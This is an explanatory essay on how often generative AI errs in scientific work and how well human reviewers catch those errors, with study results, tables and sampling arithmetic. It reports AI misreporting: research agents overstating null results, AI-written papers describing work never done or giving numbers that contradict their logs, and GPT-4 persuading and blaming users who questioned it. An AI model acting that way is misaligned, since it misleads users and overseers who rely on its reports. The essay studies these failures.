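Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*, describe data-to-paper, a program that turns a dataset and a description of it into a manuscript. Language models generate a hypothesis, write and run the analysis code, interpret the output and draft the text. Links let readers trace the numbers in the manuscript to the code and output that produced them. When the research goal was simple, about 80% to 90% of the manuscripts produced without human help had no major errors. As goals or data became more complex, human guidance became critical for accuracy.

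Between 10% and 20% of the manuscripts failed, a range that includes the popular figure of 15%. But this range counts whole manuscripts, and only those with major errors. Some of the goals also came from published papers, so the researchers knew in advance that the data could answer the question, which a scientist with a new dataset wouldn't know.

*Kosmos* (2025) describes a more ambitious system from Edison Scientific. In a run of up to 12 hours, Kosmos analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes a report that cites code or a paper for every statement. Scientists graded 102 statements from its reports.

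| Type of statement | Share accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much less reliable at interpreting results than at analyzing data. Its statements were correct 85.5% of the time on data analysis, 82.1% on the literature and 57.9% on interpretation. These percentages fit counts of 47 out of 55, 23 out of 28 and 11 out of 19. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but they are the statements a scientist would most want to use. If a finding depends on one statement of each type, and errors are independent, all three will be right only 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579).

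The grading may also be slightly generous, because graders judged some statements in a clearer form than a user would have seen. Graders could mark a statement as supported, refuted or unsure. If they were unsure because the statement was badly formed or incomplete, the evaluation team clarified it or added information and asked them to decide.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could produce research worth publishing, whereas experts in the tests above mostly judged whether statements were true. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent worked on each question for up to six days with $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. The researchers who wrote the original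 papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

Both authors rejected the papers they graded, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the engineering without help and started with ideas close to the original authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and found no effect. They presented this as a substantial result, although their tests were too weak to detect an effect. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

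The agents also got AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. As in the experiments on self-correction, the AI found faults more easily than it repaired them. The agents responded to the reviews by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. No human team got the same question and six days, so the study doesn't show how people would have done. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

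A test with newer models suggests that the problem persists. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports on 135 papers that nine AI systems wrote about open scientific problems. None met all the criteria scientists had set, and 114 (84%) had integrity defects. The most common defect was a description of work the system hadn't done, according to Inc. Russia, and some systems gave numbers that contradicted their own logs. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers without such defects, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four.

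But GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, including its own. Scientists agreed with all of its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two-thirds of those on scientific quality. The 84% is therefore less certain than a count by human experts would be, and Astra's first place is even less certain.

### Invented effects in biological data

In all these cases the AI worked on real data or cited sources that someone could look up. Generative models can also produce data, and errors there are harder to find. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports on an article in which Thomas Burger, a computational biologist at Grenoble Alpes University, examined ten possible uses of generative AI in biology. Burger mainly distinguishes output that scientists will test from output that they use as evidence. A molecule that a model wrongly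 suggests as a drug will fail in the laboratory, which wastes some time and money, but errors in measurements that a model generates become part of the evidence.

Suppose researchers measure 1,000 proteins in 20 patients and 20 healthy people, and none of the proteins is linked to the disease. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will still differ significantly between the groups by chance. The researchers then fit a generative model to each group and add 80 synthetic people to each. If the model reproduces each group's averages and spread, the chance differences stay the same size. But the statistical test now treats the data as coming from two groups of 100 real people, so smaller differences count as significant. About 380 of the 1,000 proteins would then appear to differ significantly, before any correction for multiple tests.

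The model in this example reproduced chance patterns from a small sample, and the test counted the copies as independent evidence. A model could also add a pattern that wasn't in the real data, such as a raised protein level in every synthetic patient, which would look like a marker of the disease.

*Anticipating hallucinated scientific discoveries in biology* (2026), a summary from Burger's institute, CEA-Irig, argues that the risk depends on which group receives the synthetic people. Adding them to the patients is very risky, because any undetected invention distorts the picture of the disease. Adding them to the healthy group can be acceptable, because models can learn from much more data on healthy people, and inventions would make that group more varied, so fewer differences between the groups would stand out.

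The second reason seems more important. In the example above, adding 80 synthetic people to either group alone would let about 130 proteins pass. Adding them to the healthy group is safer only if the model has learned from many people outside the study, or if its errors add variety instead of repeating the sample.

Burger is more concerned about real data that a model alters during processing. Turning raw signals from a laboratory instrument into a list of molecules takes many computational steps, and a model used in one of them might strengthen or weaken a signal, which could create a false effect or hide a real one. The researcher would see no separate, obviously invented result. Confidence scores can help. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reported that it invents structure in regions that have no fixed shape but usually gives those regions low confidence.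 This is all an argument about what can go wrong, and nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

### AI as a finder of errors

Models can also look for errors in papers that people wrote. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues at Together AI, Stanford University and two other institutions used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS and two other leading venues for AI research. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations or table entries, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The average number of mistakes found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

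To test the checker, the researchers examined all 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers they had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them. If 83.2% of flags are correct and the checker finds 60% of real mistakes, 5.9 flags per paper correspond to roughly 8.2 real mistakes (5.9 × 0.832 / 0.6), and 3.8 flags to roughly 5.3. These estimates assume that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones and that the checker was equally accurate for every year.

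The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the papers, but the share with a real mistake may be lower. With an average of 4.7 flags per paper, 17% of them false, there would be about 0.8 false flags per paper. If false flags were equally common in flawless papers and fell at random, more than half of those papers would get at least one. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The reviewers judged that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect the results or mislead readers. The checker classed 76 that way, and the two agreed on 62.

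The increase over time also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain it. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the pace of publishing is one cause. AI-assisted writing might also have contributed in the later years, but the study can't separate the two effects.

AI has found a much larger share of planted errors in medical papers than human reviewers did. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a preprint that repeated a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials with deliberately added errors. The reviewers had found 27% of the errors, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%. The comparison is partly unfair because nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they had found enough to reject the paper. The catch rate also does not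 account for false alarms, so even a useless checker that objected to every sentence would score 100%.

A case from November 2026 showed why false alarms matter. Casey Handmer announced on X that an analysis with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post said the project had audited 50,000 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) points out that nearly all of these got only a quick screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 alleged errors per paper.

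Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine some of the alleged errors. The first concerned a 2015 paper on the chemical make-up of galaxies, which claimed that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so not an error. He also said the proposed correction was barely readable and relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to defend the claim, since he had co-written a paper criticising it.

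Durrett concludes that many of the 872 entries are the AI's errors. That may be true, but Torrey looked at only a few, in papers he already knew, so his judgements can't establish what share of the list is wrong. If the list were as accurate as Bianchi and colleagues' checker, about 150 of the 872 entries would be false. The list may well be less accurate, because that checker was limited to mistakes with a clear right answer, and whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement. Experts could estimate the share that is wrong to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 entries chosen at random.

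Small checks by experts can also favour the AI. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. That is encouraging, but a checker whose flags were right only 60% of the time would still get all five right about 8% of the time.

Some AI checkers try to reproduce a paper's results. In a test described in Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, agents tested 92 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference that each had at least five testable claims. They reproduced more than two claims in only 34 papers, which doesn't show that the other 58 are unreliable. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports a study in which agents calculated a distance in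 12 reasonable ways from the same astronomical data. Their answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The correction needed to get that value was in the astronomy paper, but the agents didn't recognise why it mattered.

### The human baseline

People who quote AI error rates, including the 15% figure, rarely say how often humans make errors in the same work. Defenders of AI object to this omission. The human error rate does matter for some purposes, such as when a scientist is choosing between a model and a colleague, but a scientist deciding how carefully to check a model's answer needs only the model's error rate.

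The NeurIPS results give a partial baseline for human error. The 2021 figure of 3.8 mistakes per paper is the most useful, because those papers came out before ChatGPT and people almost certainly wrote them. Later papers may contain AI-generated text. Even the 2021 per-paper count can't be compared directly with Kosmos's 79.4%, which is a share of statements. If a paper made 300 checkable statements, the corrected figure of 5.3 mistakes would be an error rate of under 2%, but the 300 is a guess, and many of the mistakes are no worse than a reference to the wrong table.

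Mathematics provides a baseline with a clearer scale for how serious errors are. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, sorts arXiv papers by whether someone can find a counterexample to one of their claims and, if so, how much damage it does.

| Result | Before August 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
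| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |
| Claim is wrong as worded, but the intention is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1% |

Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the improvement. The fall in serious errors is uncertain because the later group contains only two papers with serious errors. The rise in papers without a counterexample is too large to be chance, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

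Mistakes in human-written answer keys can also inflate an AI's error rate. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a preprint in which researchers re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 (5%) were real physics errors by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading. After the researchers removed or repaired the bad questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose as high as 94%. Part of that rise came from easier conditions, since the new score covered only the remaining questions and, for at least one model, counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right.

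Answer keys can also be wrong when experts write new questions. In *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), iXBT reports that physicists prepared 50 unpublished research problems and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. After consulting other experts, they found that their own solutions were wrong. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An audit that doesn't also check the answer key will overstate how often a strong model is wrong.

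For some errors, though, the human baseline is close to zero. Authors have always misspelled names and copied wrong page numbers, but they seldom cited papers that didn't exist. When 20% of a model's references are invented, comparing it with people makes it look worse.

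## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

The usual safeguard against AI errors is "a human in the loop", a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it. How much this helps depends on the catch rate, the share of errors that the person finds. People miss many errors even in each other's writing, as the 2008 experiment with clinical trial reports showed. AI output could be easier to check, because reviewers know that it may contain mistakes, or harder, because the mistakes are as well written as the rest of the text.

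### The 2024 Nature study

For *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve versions of BLOOM, an open model built by a scientific collaboration. They asked the models to add numbers, solve anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and transform information, for example by rescheduling a conference agenda.

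The researchers then recruited participants online, most of them not experts. One group estimated each question's difficulty, scored from 0 to 100 as the percentage of people expected to fail it. In a second study, participants saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not a real answer), or said they were unsure. The researchers knew which answers were right, so they could count how often people accepted a wrong one.

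The researchers hoped to find a level of difficulty at which users would be safe, either because the model made almost no errors or because people noticed the ones it made. They found one only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are a special case because they are much easier to check than to solve. Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" has a difficulty of 97, but anyone can confirm in under a minute that "acknowledgements" uses the same letters. By contrast, checking an answer about which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people takes about as much knowledge as answering the question.

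The models got some easy questions wrong, so even these weren't safe. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. Hard questions weren't safe either, because the models seldom declined to answer them and participants accepted many wrong answers even though they could tell the questions were hard.

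It is less clear how many errors people miss. Zhou and colleagues plot the mistakes against difficulty but don't state an overall rate in the text. SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024) reports that people misjudged 10% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. If these are shares of the wrong answers, people caught 90% of errors on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. If they are shares of all answers, and half of the answers to hard questions were wrong, people accepted 80% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues describe their main measure as a frequency among all non-avoidant answers, which fits the second reading better.

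The study is partly out of date because it excluded models that use tools or reason at length, and some newer models decline to answer far more often than GPT-4 did. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but these are anecdotes and don't show whether people notice the errors. Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with current models. One of the researchers, Wout Schellaert, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision "is not the solution". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a study in which mostly non-expert participants had to judge graduate-level chemistry, among other things.

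### Automation bias in experts

Experts should be better at catching AI errors, but they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that generative AI could make the bias worse because its fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than is justified. The review found no study that tested this directly.

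The clearest measurement in the review comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the published results, weighted 70% for correct suggestions and 30% for wrong ones to match those 40.

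| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Rated correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about twice and the most experienced between five and six times. They may have caught somewhat more of the errors than this, since a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong rating.

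The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. The less experienced radiologists made the ratings worse, because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and overruled about a fifth of the right ones. Even the most experienced radiologists barely improved on the suggestions. This was a simulation with one number per image, not text from a language model, and 30% is a high error rate for a medical product. But it shows that adding an expert reviewer doesn't necessarily make the result more accurate.

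*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below the level participants reached without AI. According to the review, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check.

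The people who gain most from AI also tend to be the least able to spot its errors, which makes choosing a reviewer difficult. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit, and having the model reason further didn't restore it.

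Experts can also trust AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on diagnostic cases by itself, but giving physicians access to it did not significantly improve their reasoning compared with conventional resources. Experiments therefore need to include both correct and wrong AI answers and report how often reviewers reject each.

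### When the model argues back

Users who suspect an error often ask the chatbot about it. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this with GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged the conversations and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

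Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes three stages in GPT-4's responses to consultants who questioned its recommendation. It first produced more statistics and information in support of the recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After more challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and blamed the user for not providing financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", and found that the replies became more intense the harder consultants pushed.

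The study is good evidence that GPT-4 could respond this way, but weaker evidence about how often such responses mislead people. Walsh reports the tactics but not how many consultants accepted a wrong answer because of them. The study also doesn't compare GPT-4's replies with those of a model told to reply neutrally. A long argument will contain more kinds of persuasion than a short one, whoever is arguing, so some of the escalation may reflect the length of the conversations. GPT-4 could also have used the same tactics to defend a correct recommendation.

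Accounts of the sample differ too. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Perhaps 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the output. The 4,339 prompts may come from the larger group, since they would average about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72. The conversations may also be several years old, because the study may have used data from an earlier experiment. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment, which had more than 750 BCG consultants as participants and was run with scholars from the same three universities and one other.

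Many users will recognise the opposite behaviour, in which a chatbot backs down. Axios mentions the chatbot that replies "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" and then makes another error. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, models asked to review their work also abandoned correct answers. So whether a model insists or gives in is weak evidence of whether its original answer was right. Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies and having a separate model criticise the output. Checking facts elsewhere makes sense even if persuasion bombing is rare, because an outside source doesn't depend on the model.

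A controlled experiment offers more encouraging evidence that people can resist a model's wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants answered questions while a language model or a paid human tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive than the humans overall, and its messages were longer and more complex. However, participants followed the deceptive model less and less as the questions went on, but kept following the truthful one. Those who had resisted the deceptive model once were also much less likely to follow it later.

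### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it best from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. After a long run of harmless bags, a screener stops searching each image sooner and needs stronger evidence to flag a bag.

The same could happen with AI text. Axios suggests that people might stop checking once AI is right often enough, but gives no data. No experiment with AI text appears to have tested this directly by mixing the same wrong answers with different numbers of right ones and comparing the catch rates. Participants in the persuasion experiment grew warier of a model that kept misleading them, which is consistent with the effect, since people who rarely meet an error have less reason to become wary. The ten correct suggestions at the start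 of the mammogram study may have made the radiologists less careful, but every radiologist saw them, so the study can't show how much difference they made.

If the effect does apply to AI text, experiments will overstate how many errors people catch in practice, because they usually include far more errors than a good model would make. It would also reduce the benefit of better models. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors when 15% of answers are wrong. The model then improves until only 2% are wrong, and the catch rate either stays the same, drops to 30% or drops to zero because the reviewer stops checking. (These catch rates are invented for illustration.)

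| Answers wrong | Errors caught | Errors left per 1,000 answers | Answers read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 70% | 45 | 10 |
| 2% | 70% | 6 | 71 |
| 2% | 30% | 14 | 167 |
| 2% | None | 20 | – |

The better model leaves fewer errors in every case, even with no checking. Unchecked, it would leave more errors than the old model with a reviewer only if that reviewer had caught more than 87% of the errors. So the prevalence effect is not a reason to prefer a less accurate model. But although the better model makes 7.5 times fewer errors, the user ends up with only about three times fewer if the catch rate falls to 30%.

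The last column helps explain why a reviewer might lose interest. At first, the reviewer catches one error for every 10 answers read, but later only one for every 167. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if developers have fixed the obvious ones first. And people who trust a model more may give it more important work, so fewer errors could still do more harm.

### What helps reviewers and what it costs

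Warning the reviewer about particular answers can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

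Qazi and colleagues had reviewers score the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings made a difference only in the three cases with errors, the gain in those cases would be about 15 points. The score measures reasoning quality, so it doesn't translate directly into a catch rate. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

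The warnings may work less well outside the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. Other models often share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, as Kim and colleagues found, so the light would sometimes be green next to a wrong answer. Half of the trial's cases also contained an error, far more than a physician should see in normal use.

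Simpler warnings have had some success. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of ways to guide people's reliance on language models, such as showing a general disclaimer or highlighting uncertain passages. Disclaimers that stayed on screen tended to improve people's judgement of when to rely on the model. The other methods could reduce over-reliance but made decisions take longer. Highlighting uncertain passages also requires a signal that tracks the model's errors.

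*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that showing people the reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation as well as a right one.

Links to sources should work better, because they make an answer easier to check and people defer less when checking is easy. This is an inference, since these studies didn't compare catch rates with and without links. A link also helps only if the reviewer opens it and reads enough to see whether the source supports the claim. Review can work well when the reviewer has a good idea of what the text should say, as in medical dictation. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition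 notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These are probably shares of notes with at least one such error, in which case review removed all such errors from about seven in eight of the faulty notes. However, speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and a doctor who dictated a note can notice a wrong word more easily than an invented but plausible finding.

Links don't help much with omissions, because there is no sentence to click on. According to *For the record*, clinicians find omissions particularly hard to spot in AI-generated notes, and software also has trouble detecting them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions of information. Combining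 several systems could give a human reviewer a much more complete list of things to check, but the list would also include every system's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. This should prevent the AI's answer from influencing their first judgement, and any disagreement between the two shows them where to look more closely. There is little evidence for this method with generative AI, and it saves no time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task and the AI only provides a second opinion. That may be acceptable for a radiologist rating a mammogram, but not for a scientist who wanted the AI to write a literature review for them.

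Even ordinary checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. In a separate comparison, the software took only about a minute to draft a note on a 15-minute appointment. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises the same problem for AI-drafted replies to patients, after an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians.

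Time pressure probably makes checking worse, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Axios expects workers to cut corners as employers ask them to do more. It also cites a March 2026 paper, which found that service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content failed to do so mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If so, some reviewers miss errors because they have no reason to look for them, and better warnings would help them little unless someone also checked their work.

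## Supervision of generative AI in scientific work

A laboratory that uses generative AI has to decide how much of the output to check, and against what. A reviewer can check every claim, only the claims the model marks as doubtful, or a random sample. A test outside the model, such as a program that looks up references, can do some of the checking. The laboratory can also keep AI out of some tasks.

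### How many errors each arrangement leaves

Suppose an AI-written report contains 1,000 claims, 150 of them wrong. Assume that a reviewer corrects every error they find and never changes a correct claim.

A reviewer who reads everything and catches 70% of the errors leaves 45 of them, so 4.5% of the claims are still wrong. (A catch rate of 70% is higher than the radiologists and peer reviewers in the experiments managed.) Now suppose the model flags 300 claims as doubtful, and these contain 105 of the 150 errors. A reviewer who reads only those 300 and catches every error in them also leaves 45, for 30% of the reading. The results match because both reviewers find 70% of all errors:

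errors left = 150 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

Here *s* is the share of the errors that are in the claims the reviewer reads, and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches.

| What people do | Claims read | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 150 |
| Read everything, catch 70% | 1,000 | 45 |
| Read the 300 flagged claims, catch every error in them | 300 | 45 |
| Read the 300 flagged claims, catch 70% | 300 | 77 |
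| Read 300 flagged claims when the flags carry no information, catch every error in them | 300 | 105 |
| Have a program find 30 invented references, then read the rest and catch 70% | 970 | 36 |

If the reviewer catches only 70% of the errors in the flagged claims, about 77 errors remain in total. So reading just the flagged claims matches reading everything only if the reviewer catches a larger share of the errors on the shorter list. That is possible, because a reviewer who could spend one minute on each of 1,000 claims can spend more than three minutes on each of 300. More than a third of the flagged claims are wrong, which also gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. But extra time won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

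If the flags carry no information, the 300 flagged claims are no better than a random selection. They then contain 45 errors, and even perfect checking leaves 105. The reviewer can test the flags by also checking a random 100 of the 700 unflagged claims. This sample should contain about 6 errors if the flags work as in the example, where 45 of the 700 are wrong (6.4%), and about 15 if the flags carry no information.

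The errors that good flagging misses are mostly ones in which the model has high confidence, such as popular misconceptions, and a second model used to flag claims would miss some of them too. A reviewer who caught every error in the flagged claims and 70% of the errors in the other 700 would leave about 14, but would have to read every claim.

An outside test can remove some errors before anyone starts reading. If 30 of the 150 errors are invented references, a program that looks up every reference could find all of them. A reviewer who catches 70% of the other 120 would then miss 36. The program's catch rate also won't fall when errors become rare, as a bored reviewer's might.

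Banning a use of AI prevents the AI's errors, but people then have to do the work, and they make errors too. Suppose 100 of the claims interpret results and 42 of those are wrong, which is the rate at which interpretations from the AI system Kosmos failed. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors would miss about 13 of the 42. Having scientists write the interpretations themselves is therefore more accurate only if their text ends up with fewer than 13 errors. The case for a ban is stronger where no later check would expose the error. The clearest example is measurements that a model generates and scientists then use as evidence.

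### What a random sample can show

Checking a random sample is a good way to estimate how many errors a report contains, but a poor way to remove them. If 45 of a random 300 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the error rate of the whole report is probably between 12% and 18%, and correcting those 45 leaves about 105 errors. Even a sample of 20 gives a useful warning, because it has a 96% chance of containing at least one error if 15% of the claims are wrong. The laboratory can then reject the report or have someone read all of it.

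For output that should be nearly free of errors, the useful calculation is how large a sample without errors has to be. If a share *p* of claims is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly chosen claims contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is 0.0495. So if 1% or more of the claims were wrong, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean. This is what it means for 299 claims without an error to support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. (It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, which would also depend on what was known beforehand.)

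Stricter limits require much larger samples. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 claims without an error, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the sample contains one error, it has to include 473 claims to support the 1% limit. The reviewer should choose the sample size in advance, because someone who discards each sample that contains an error and draws another will eventually get one without errors. In a closed batch of 1,000 claims, 258 without an error are enough for the 1% limit, because they make up about a quarter of the batch.

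These numbers hold only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, finding none in 299 claims supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below 1.4%, and supporting the 1% limit takes 427 claims. This correction works only if the catch rate is known and applies to every kind of error. If the reviewer never notices omissions, a sample with no detected errors gives no information about how common omissions are, whatever its size.

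The sample must also be random. A reviewer who picks the claims that are easiest to look up will probably find too few errors. Checking all 20 claims in each of 15 reports isn't equivalent to checking 300 claims drawn one by one from many reports, because errors cluster within texts. The result applies only to the batch sampled, or to later output made in the same way, so a new model, prompt or subject requires a new sample.

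### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention is a statistical method that uses marked answers to set a confidence threshold for future ones. The model answers when its confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. The threshold comes with a mathematical guarantee about how often the model will give a wrong answer.

Suppose researchers want the model to answer at most 5% of new questions wrongly. They collect 999 questions of the kind they plan to ask, called the calibration set, record the model's answers and confidences, and mark each answer right or wrong. Then they lower the threshold as far as they can while letting through no more than 49 wrong answers. In general, with *n* calibration questions and a target of α, the number *k* of wrong answers that pass the threshold must satisfy

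(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

In this case, 50/1,000 is exactly 5%.

To prove this, we pool the new question with the 999 others. If the model answers the new question and gets it wrong, its confidence is at or above the threshold, and at most 49 of the other wrong answers reach that threshold. The new answer must therefore be among the 50 most confident wrong answers to the 1,000 questions. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new answer is among those 50 is at most 50 in 1,000.

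The proof does not require the model's confidence to be informative. If 15% of answers are wrong and the confidence is random, the guarantee still holds, but the model has to decline about two-thirds of the questions to meet the 5% target. It can answer more if its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example with 1,000 claims, withholding the 300 flagged ones leaves 45 errors, or 4.5% of the total, which meets the target while keeping 70% of the claims.

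The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Of the 700 claims that remain in the example, 6.4% are wrong. A model that answered only 200 of 1,000 questions could get 50 of them wrong, a quarter of its answers, and still satisfy the guarantee. Limiting the attempted-error rate requires a different calculation, because that rate doesn't always fall when the threshold rises.

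The guarantee also applies to the average error rate over all questions, not to the rate for each subject. Suppose nine in ten medical questions concern common diseases, and the model gets 3% of those wrong. It could get 23% of the questions on rare diseases wrong and still have an overall error rate of 5%.

If a clinic for rare diseases then used the same threshold, the error rate would be 23%, and the method would not warn the doctors. The guarantee no longer holds because the clinic's questions don't come from the same source as the calibration set. It also stops holding if the developer updates the model or users phrase their questions differently. Statisticians can sometimes restore it by giving more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but they need to know how the mix of questions has changed, and the calibration set must contain enough similar questions.

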